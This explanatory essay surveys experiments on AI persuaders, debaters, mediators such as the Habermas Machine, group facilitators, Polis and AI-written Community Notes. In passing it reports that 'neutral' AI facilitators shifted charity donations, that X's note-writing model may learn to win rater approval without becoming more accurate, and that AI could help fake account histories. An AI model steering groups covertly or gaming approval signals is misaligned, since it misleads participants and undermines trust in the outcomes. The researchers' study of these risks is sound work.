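People do discount persuaders, but they seem to care more about motives than about whether the persuader is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 people that labelling a chatbot as AI barely changed how much it persuaded them, while disclosing that it intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale.

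Perceived political bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the side of the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with the strongest one. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34 per cent without a warning and 22 per cent with the strongest one.

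Participants who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more than those who didn't, unlike Alexander, who nods at theories about the Bronze Age and refuses to change his mind. They were also less willing to have an AI challenge their political opinions again, so such warnings could mean fewer people hear the other side at all.

Discounting can also widen the gap when everyone hears both sides. Suppose each camp discounts the other side's machine by 28 per cent but not its own. The opposing argument then moves people by 7.2 points, while their own side's argument still moves them by 10. The lower camp falls to 27.2, the upper camp rises to 72.8, and the gap grows from 40 to 45.6. The one-sided discount is a guess, because nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party.

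### Rival machines before the same judges

Few trials have tested competing AI persuaders, and no known trial has had rival machines try to win over the same people on a question of policy. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an election study in which each participant talked with a chatbot for one side only. Velez and Liu showed some participants arguments on both sides, but only as written texts, with no exchange between the sides.

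The closest test concerns matters of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, they questioned a single AI adviser that argued for a side assigned at random. In others, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The models could cite sources, including unreliable ones, but participants could base their judgements only on the models' arguments.

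| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64% | 71% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62% | 69% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63% | 56% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59% | 64% |

A single adviser often changed people's answers, whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. When it argued for the truth, people who had been wrong switched to the right answer 75 per cent of the time. When it argued for a falsehood, only 49 per cent of those who had been right kept their answer. After a debate, people changed their answers less often, but the changes were more often improvements.

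Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points, so the sceptics remained about two points less accurate than the others. The groups would still agree more often, because two people who are both right about a true-or-false claim must agree. If their mistakes were unrelated, a mainstream judge and a sceptic would have given the same answer 53 per cent of the time before the debates and 58 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser, agreement would have fallen from 52.5 to 51.7 per cent.

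These gains are small, and the conditions favoured debate. The researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had completed the single-adviser sessions, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage over the single adviser may therefore come from better and more practised judges. The judges also spent about 11 minutes on each claim, which few people would do for every argument in a large consultation.

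Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges. Again, a single adviser could help the judges a great deal or seriously mislead them, while debate was more reliable. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended partly on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

Whether the better argument wins also depends on the judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which put competing legal arguments to AI judges, suggests that a judge who can't tell which argument is stronger will find both equally convincing and hardly move. A weak judge can therefore be easy for a single persuader to sway, yet hard to move when two disagree. Even when both sides use the same model, one could get a better advocate for the same price, because models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own, according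 to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025).

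## Can an AI mediator bring a small group to agreement?

Unlike machines that argue for rival sides, an AI mediator looks for something that both sides can accept. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and published the results in *Science* in October 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

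### How the machine writes a statement

The machine works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes a deal. Group members never talk to one another. In the trials, groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member first writes a short opinion, averaging 65 words. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model, called the personalised reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how strongly that person would agree with each draft. The machine converts these predictions into a ranking for each member and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, as if the members had voted.

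The members then rank several of the machine's statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member privately critiques the winner. The machine uses the critiques, the opinions and the winning statement to write revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the winning revision.

The developers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on earlier participants' rankings. They also tested the machine with parts removed, and Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed most to members' endorsement. The drafting and reward models were both versions of Chinchilla, which was small and dated even in 2024. The reward model still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model with no special training for the task, but current models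 are much stronger and might close that gap.

### Three people, three drafts

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each write a paragraph about the Bloomfield Track, and the machine produces three drafts. The reward model might predict these levels of agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Draft 1: seal the road | Draft 2: leave it unsealed and add drains | Draft 3: close it except to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
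| Ann | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Ben | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Cara | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Average | 53 | 62 | 65 |

Draft 2 beats draft 1 because Ben and Cara prefer it, and beats draft 3 because Ann and Ben prefer it. The Schulze method always selects a draft that wins all its head-to-head contests, so draft 2 wins. Cara had ranked leaving the road alone last because of the mud, and that ranking had caused the earlier majority cycle. The drains deal with the mud. A mediator can sometimes end a deadlock by writing an option that nobody had put on the ballot.

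If the drafts form a cycle, the Schulze method compares chains of victories between them, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the drafts.

A machine that chose the highest average would pick draft 3, because of Cara's 95. The developers tried averaging in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues now think that averaging relies on the questionable assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's, and that it may reward exaggeration. With rankings, Cara gains nothing by sounding more passionate about her first choice, but she could still gain by hiding that drains would satisfy her. The reward model would then put draft 2 at the bottom of her ranking, and the cycle would return, producing a three-way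 tie that her favourite might win. The developers accept that people who use the machine repeatedly might learn to manipulate it, and say that more research is needed on how likely this is.

Suppose everyone is honest and draft 2 also wins the real vote. Ann complains in her critique that floods cut residents off every year, so the machine adds a promise to repair the lowest stretches before each wet season. If Ben and Cara don't mind the promise, the group now has a statement that Ann likes better and nobody likes less.

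### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. Those statements averaged 126 words against 105, and longer statements got better ratings, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers allowed for length. A separate set of 155 readers judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view, although the researchers report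 greater perceived fairness for the machine in the paper's opening summary.

The machine's lead of 56 to 44 over trained amateurs is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. The human mediators also could not revise their statements after criticism, and revision seems to help a great deal. In other groups, where the machine did revise, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers gave 50 further groups a mixture of statements, some of which the machine had written without seeing the critiques. Members ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher.

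### Did anyone change their mind?

The researchers also asked participants for their positions on each question before and after the discussions. They measured division as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100.

In the three main sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The researchers measured positions immediately afterwards, so the changes may have faded, as most of the effect of a persuasive conversation does.

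Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of discussions and hadn't changed in 60 per cent. Yet in two thirds of discussions they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Many evidently found that the statement put their existing view better than they had, or at least left room for it.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their groups ended as divided as they had begun, which suggests that the statements reduced division in the other groups. It may not matter much who writes the statement, since opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

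The machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. The researchers estimated this by converting each text into numbers and placing it on a line between the two sides of the question. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions 29 per cent of the weight. After the critiques, that rose to 36 per cent, probably because the minority had more to criticise. These weights are rough, because an opinion's place on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with its writer's stated position. The majority still grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions against 20 to 26 per cent, so a minority could gain influence over the wording while losing supporters.

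### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment site. For a harder test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in spring 2023 and considered nine questions in small groups. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and their groups also ended less divided than they began.

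On some questions, groups that had no contact with one another shifted their views in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51. Views on Brexit didn't change.

The AI mediator might have pushed every group in the same direction. The researchers tested this by checking whether groups were more likely to move towards the side their statements favoured. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was in that direction, so a small push remains possible. The assembly also had no unmediated groups for comparison, so people might have changed their minds just from thinking about prisons for fifteen minutes.

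The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real citizens' assemblies rely on, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group believes something false about prisons, their statement will probably repeat it.

### Agreement without conversation

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine doesn't produce deliberation. For each question, members write twice and vote twice, always alone, and nobody has to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. He thinks deliberation should help people work out what they want, while the machine takes their preferences as given and finds the text that best satisfies them. The procedure also always ends with a group statement, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He points out that Habermas asked people to be open to agreement but did not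 regard it as the necessary result. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce.

The political theorist also objects to who sets the agenda. The developers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate the actual questions from them, and then removed any that might provoke offensive comments. This is a weaker objection to the machine itself because, as he grants, a community could give it its own questions.

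In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra complains that the researchers never measured whether participants came to trust or respect the people they disagreed with. He thinks much of the useful work of democracy happens through friction between people. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they assume a machine is neutral.

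Tessler and colleagues reply that keeping members apart has advantages, because people may be more candid when nobody can judge them for their views. In surveys after the trials, participants said that they had influenced the outcome most of the time and had almost never felt unwanted pressure. Tessler and colleagues concede that the format does little to build trust or empathy, and that without trust and empathy, a policy people support in principle may fail in practice. They see the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, and "common ground" as whatever people will accept for the purposes of a conversation. This could include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for a later vote.

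That reply only partly answers the complaint that the machine must always produce agreement. A group might well endorse an accurate account of its disagreement, but the developers trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and a comfortable compromise may score higher. The claim that the machine takes preferences as given is also too strong, because some participants changed sides. But they did so after reading a draft, without hearing anyone defend it. Westwood's findings about arguments addressed to a particular person suggest that a group loses something when its members can't answer one another.

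### Do people endorse statements because they are vague?

Everyone might endorse a statement that says almost nothing. Tessler and colleagues accept that maximising endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements, but say those in their small groups were informative. The outside readers found them more informative than the human mediators' statements.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vagueness wins support. It measures how much people disagree about what a statement means in particular cases. Suppose ten readers judge whether the statement "the road should serve the community without harming the forest" permits sealing one steep stretch. If a share *x* of them say yes, the case scores 4*x*(1 − *x*). The score is 1 if five say yes, 0.36 if nine do and 0 if all ten do. A statement's ambiguity is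 its average score over many cases.

Dong and colleagues used language models to generate the cases and simulate the readers. They expected ambiguous statements to attract broader support, because people could postpone disagreeing until someone had to apply the statement. They found no such relationship in data from two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

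This result is somewhat reassuring, but the readers were simulated, and the researchers had checked the simulation against real people on only one subject. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped build the Habermas Machine. The result seems to conflict with the tests by Low and colleagues, in which the most concrete statements lost the support of AI agents. The findings may be compatible, because a statement can be clear without being concrete. For example, "Nobody may seal the road" leaves little room for interpretation but doesn't specify what an official should do about the mud.

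### When the AI joins the conversation

Unlike the Habermas Machine, an AI facilitator joins a conversation among the group's members to summarise, ask questions or prompt someone who has gone quiet. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 879 people, who worked in groups of three to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and then split it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence over the donations.

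In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator mainly summarised. The other looked for specific problems, such as a silent member or hasty agreement, and tried to fix them. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three members chose the same split.

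| Facilitator | Average agreement before | Average agreement after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Summariser | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Problem-solver | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

The differences between the gains were not statistically significant. The other experiment compared facilitators based on Gemini, Claude and GPT models and had no unfacilitated rounds.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made sure everyone was heard, but the groups' behaviour doesn't support this. The three members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages with one. The summariser wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the three humans combined. After each round, participants rated how well they had been heard, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator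 and 4.4 with either facilitator.

People who haven't used an AI facilitator may be less keen. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was involved, especially if they were already sceptical about AI. The survey showed them no examples of an AI's work. People seem to like using an AI facilitator more than they like the idea of one, though novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm in the charity experiments.

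### How a neutral facilitator moved money

The facilitators were supposed to be neutral, and the researchers had told both facilitators in the larger experiment not to introduce their own ideas. Yet some charities received noticeably more or less money when a facilitator was present. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-solver and 3.8 points less with the summariser than they did in groups without a facilitator.

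Parisi and colleagues didn't design the experiment to detect such shifts, and with 18 comparisons (nine charities for each of two facilitators), a few differences would appear by chance. But if the facilitators had no effect, each shift this large would occur less than once in a thousand times, so the shifts would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The transcripts suggest that a facilitator can change a decision by summarising the discussion, even without favouring any side. Suppose two members want to give a charity about 35 per cent of the money and the third casually suggests 10. In an ordinary chat, the others might ignore the third suggestion. If a facilitator lists every proposal, it gives 10 per cent the same prominence as 35, and the group may start to bargain between them. The facilitators often repeated unusual proposals in this way,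 and their effect tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations already varied widely.

A group using the Habermas Machine could also be steered in other ways. Members can only choose among the drafts it shows them, and its reward model may misjudge people who express themselves unusually. Tessler and colleagues point out that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing members the machine's predictions about them and letting them correct any mistakes.

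*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes going further by linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the system would regenerate the clause without that contribution and compare the two versions. Members could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and people would have to ratify the final text. These are only proposals so far. They would help more with a written statement than with a five-minute chat, where a facilitator's summary may influence members before anyone can challenge it.

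### What each machine had to beat

The Habermas Machine reduced division and the charity facilitators didn't, but the facilitators faced a harder test. In the *Science* experiments, the people without a mediator read one another's opinions but couldn't reply. Tessler and colleagues describe this as directly exchanging views, which overstates it. The unfacilitated charity groups could ask questions, make offers and split the difference, and this alone raised their agreement by nearly 29 points. At least half of their discussions ended in complete agreement, which left little for a facilitator to improve. The *Science* experiments don't show whether the Habermas Machine would do better than five people talking to one another.

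The groups also had to agree on different things. One sentence can acknowledge both Ann's concern about floods and Cara's about mud, but a dollar given to one charity can't go to another. The charity groups had to agree on exact numbers, although they also had a financial reason to do so. Participants in the *Science* experiments only had to find a paragraph acceptable, and their decision had no consequences. Tessler and colleagues themselves ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

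Language models may also be better suited to drafting than to facilitating. The Habermas Machine can discard dozens of drafts before anyone sees one, and members read its statement when they are ready. A facilitator has to decide in seconds whether to interrupt. Some participants in the charity experiments complained that the facilitator broke the flow of the conversation or asked them to repeat themselves.

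The discussions lasted only five minutes, and the researchers used simple instructions. They had no human facilitators for comparison, so their results can't show whether a person would have done better.

### When members know different things

Everyone in the charity experiments had the same information. Parisi and colleagues suggested that a facilitator might help more when members know different things, and a later experiment supports this. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members could see four of them, and each member could also see two that the others couldn't. The researchers arranged the information so that each member started with a different favourite, and a group could identify the best candidate only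 by pooling what its members knew. Each member received a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

A language model checked the chat every ten seconds. After each new message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise, to encourage a quiet member or to argue against an emerging consensus. It took the highest-scoring action if the score was above 70 out of 100. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to members privately. It had no access to the candidates' attributes, so it couldn't work out the answer for the group.

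All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator. With a facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did so, whether the facilitator wrote to everyone or to members privately. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. Groups whose facilitator wrote to everyone shared an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator.

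AI facilitators may also be better than inexperienced human ones at getting people to share what they know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that groups shared more facts when an AI facilitated. The AI addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators, almost a quarter of whom never did so. But Parisi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that AI facilitation may not reliably improve a group's performance, so sharing more facts may not be enough to improve it.

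The hiring task had a right answer that all three members wanted to find. Some disputes about the Track also have an answer that everyone wants to find, such as whether the road is washing mud into the sea, and a facilitator could help by getting the one neighbour who has measured it to speak up. A facilitator would probably help Ann and Cara less, because they could agree about the mud and still want different things for the road.

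## Can agreement be found among thousands of contributors?

A facilitator can help three people pool what they know, but eight thousand people can't hold a conversation. Reading one three-minute argument from everyone else would take each of them 400 hours. Methods for groups of this size usually ask people to quickly judge statements of a sentence or two, and use software to look for agreement in their responses.

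### Voting on sentences

Polis is an open-source website on which anyone can submit a short statement and everyone else can vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to one another. The software groups people who voted similarly, then searches for statements with support in every group.

One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 100 people vote on the Bloomfield Track, and the software finds a group of 80 who mostly want access and a group of 20 who mostly want to protect the forest.

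| Statement | Access group agrees | Forest group agrees | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the road | 90% | 5% | 73% | 0.05 |
| Fix the drains before the wet season | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.53 |

Sealing the road comes out slightly ahead in a simple count, but the drains come out far ahead when ranked by the product. Revel and Pénigaud point out that methods like this assume a statement represents the public if people with little else in common endorse it. The 80 might reasonably object that they wanted a sealed road and got a promise about drains.

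### A million votes in Bowling Green

In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask people what they wanted its main city, Bowling Green, to become. The county has about 150,000 residents, and its chamber of commerce expects 233,000 by 2050. Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* reports that 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days. They submitted 3,940 unique ideas, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*, and Google's Gemini sorted these into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

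Polis divides the reading among participants, which an exchange of essays can't do. The average participant voted on 131 ideas, which takes 11 minutes at five seconds each. Voting on every idea would take five and a half hours. Participants cast only about 3 per cent of the possible votes, but each idea still received about 260 on average.

Residents agreed on many issues. The head of the county government told Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that over 80 per cent of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. About a week before the campaign closed, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that there was broad support for easing traffic on Scottsville Road, replacing trees lost in storms and having fewer vape shops.

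Eight groups of volunteers then combined the results with their own discussions. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) lists the nine priorities that the groups presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The first is to tell the area's story more consistently. Another includes riverfront development, a larger convention centre and an indoor sports complex. None of the nine short descriptions mentions Scottsville Road.

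The document will be the basis for a new land use and development plan. According to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the plan is expected by the end of 2027, after another round of meetings and surveys. More than a year after the vote, the county had a list of aspirations but still had to work out the policies.

Revel and Pénigaud would probably approve of this caution. They think such tools should help a public find its direction, as a compass does, and they warn against making the results binding. Bowling Green's vote would have been a poor basis for a binding decision. People voted on each idea separately, so they could support new sidewalks and oppose the tax to pay for them. The participants were also only about 5 per cent of the county's population and had chosen to take part. Because the organisers collected no demographic data, they found it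 hard to tell who was missing.

### A statement for every sizeable group

Polis can overlook a group that wants something nobody else does. Generative social choice, developed by Sara Fish and colleagues, addresses this by producing a short list of statements, called a slate, on which every large enough group of like-minded people is entitled to representation.

Suppose *n* people need a slate of *k* statements. The method assigns each person to one statement, dividing people as evenly as possible. The slate is fair unless, for some rating *r*, there is a group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate another statement at least *r* but all rate their assigned statements below *r*. The other statement can be any text, including one that nobody has written yet.

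With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Suppose 60 people want the Track sealed, 22 want it closed and 18 want it left alone. Each person would rate a statement of their own view 90 out of 100 and any other statement 10. The five most popular statements might all be versions of "seal the road". That slate would be unfair, because the 22 people who want the Track closed would rate "close the road" 90 and the statement they were assigned only 10.

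A fair slate could have three statements for sealing the road and one for closing it, which would represent 80 people. The fifth must represent the 18 who want the road left alone and the two remaining people who want it closed. Perhaps all 20 would rate "leave the road unsealed but close it in the wet season" at 60. If there is no other statement that all 20 would rate higher, the slate is fair. The 18 can't demand a statement of their own, because they are two people short of the required 20.

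To build a slate, a language model first looks for the statement that some 20 people would rate most highly, judged by the lowest rating among them. It sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that this produces a fair slate if the model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. Real models do this only approximately. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tested GPT-4.1 on two questions about work and pay and found that it predicted people's positions from interviews with an average accuracy of 82 per cent.

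A fair slate may contain very little agreement. In the example, the only compromise is the fifth statement, and four-fifths of the people are not part of it. A council can use the slate to see which views it has to reconcile and how many people hold each one.

### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Community Notes, on the social network X, publishes a text only if people who usually disagree both approve of it. Volunteers write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then models each rating roughly like this:

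rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates all these quantities from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics, and publishes notes whose helpfulness is high enough. Li and Bakker (2026) say in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the estimated viewpoints closely match the political left-right divide.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, this example ignores the baseline and the raters' generosity. If everyone on the right rates a note 1 and everyone on the left rates it 0, its average is 0.8. But its helpfulness is only 0.5, because 0.5 plus a slant of 0.5 times the rater's viewpoint gives 1 for the right and 0 for the left. A second note that averages 0.7 on each side has a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks higher.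 Adding more raters on the right would raise the first note's average but not its helpfulness.

The software also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a note needs about ten ratings to have a chance of being published. Volunteers' attention therefore limits how many notes X can publish, no matter how many people or machines write them.

### What happened when machines began writing notes

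X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025, but people still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker built one of the first AI writers and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. X published 13 per cent of the AI writer's 1,614 notes, compared with 18 per cent of the notes people wrote on the same posts.

The AI's notes were at a disadvantage because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Human notes usually came first and received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre rated the AI's notes higher on average than the human ones. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

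Other counts also show a higher publication rate for AI writers. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that X published 18 per cent of them, more than double the human rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) gives rates of 14.1 per cent for AI notes and 9.0 per cent for human ones. These counts don't compare notes on the same posts, so some of the gap may come from AI writers choosing posts where a note was likely to be published.

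Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X's owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that X's own AI writer proposed 41 per cent of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52 per cent of those published. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be published as everyone else's. Even so, it got a note published on at most about one in ten of the posts it wrote about.

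The increase in machine-written text has not overwhelmed the raters, partly because X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit a day. The limit depends on the writer's recent score, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A score of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. X's own AI writer also skips posts that are unlikely to get a note and withdraws notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. As a result, it used 22 per cent of all ratings to produce more than half of the published notes. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the total number of notes published each day by people and machines rose by 86 per cent.

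Miller and colleagues say that AI writers add to human work rather than replacing it. On 42 per cent of posts with a published note, no human had proposed one, and the researchers infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for an alternative. But X's writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts where it and another writer both wrote notes, so some volunteers may have stopped trying. Indicator is more worried about concentration, since the languages and topics that get notes now depend on how a handful of people set up their bots. DiResta (2026) says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

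Approval from both sides is good evidence that a note is accurate, but a system trained to win approval could get better at winning it without becoming more accurate. X's note-writing model learned from records of what volunteers had found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that they probably wouldn't like. Miller and colleagues measured how often volunteers approved of the system's notes, which can't rule out this problem.

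X has also tried collaborative notes, which an AI revises in response to people's feedback. Only 1.8 per cent reached helpful status. This may be due to a lack of raters rather than to the feedback, because half of these notes had five raters or fewer and they needed ten.

### Copied arguments and invented people

Language models make it easy to submit the same idea many times in different words. In social choice theory, options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing clones of an option never changes the outcome, except perhaps which clone wins.

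Many familiar rules fail this test. Suppose 55 people want the Track open and 45 want it closed. If each person votes for one option and someone adds a second version of "open", the 55 may split 28 to 27, and "closed" wins. Under the Borda count, copying helps an option instead. With two options, "open" wins by 55 points to 45. If someone adds a copy of "closed" that everyone ranks just below the original, a first place is now worth two points and a second place one, so "open" gets 110 points and "closed" gets 145. The Schulze method is independent of clones.

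Copies of a statement don't split the vote in Polis, because people judge each statement separately, but they can distort how the software groups voters. Two people who disagree on one statement in ten look very similar to it. If 19 rewordings of the disputed statement are added, the same two people disagree on 20 statements out of 29, and the software may put them in opposite camps. Copies also waste voters' time. Partway through Bowling Green's campaign, according to Horowitz, moderation had cut about 5,500 statements to nearly 3,500, mostly by removing redundant ones.

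Moderators could do this because they could compare the texts, but that doesn't reveal how many people wrote them. Suppose a council receives twelve messages, each from a different account, saying that the Track washes mud into the sea and should close. Nine other people want the road sealed.

| | Twelve neighbours with one account each | One neighbour with twelve accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about mud | 12 | 12 |
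| Different arguments after merging | 1 | 1 |
| People who want the road closed | 12 | 1 |
| Correct result of a vote | Close, 12 to 9 | Seal, 9 to 1 |

Merging works equally well in both cases, because the council has one claim about mud to investigate. But if the council sees only the messages and votes, it can't tell the two cases apart, so any rule will give the same result in both and be wrong in one. A better language model can't solve this if the accounts contain no clues about who is behind them. The council needs some information about that, which is why public bodies turn to identity checks.

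A voting rule resists false names if nobody can gain by posing as several people. In 2008, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer showed that if such a rule must treat two options alike, the most it can do is adopt an option when everyone prefers it and otherwise toss a coin. It can't let a majority decide, because someone on the losing side could then reverse the result by inventing voters.

False names affect the large-scale methods differently. One of the 100 people choosing a slate of five could secure a place for a statement by inventing 24 others, since 25 of 124 is just over a fifth. On Polis, a few invented voters who reject everything might form their own group and lower every statement's product. Community Notes should be harder to manipulate, because an attacker needs accounts with a history of disagreement to fake agreement between opponents, but AI could help build those histories.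 X requires AI writers to have a verified email address and phone number, which makes false names harder to create but doesn't rule them out.

### Sending an agent instead

With an AI mediator, members still have to write down their opinions, read drafts and come back as the discussion changes. Low and colleagues argue that human attention therefore limits participation, however quickly the mediator works. On Habermolt, the website they launched, each user has an AI agent that can do these tasks for them.

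The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins any for which it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion, ranks the group's candidate statements and may add its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, or about 15 each. Many of their users would not have known that a particular discussion was happening.

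The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. It was 0.747 for agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive either. The most likely explanation is that models produce their default opinions when they have little information about their user's. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the people who completed one may have been unusual.

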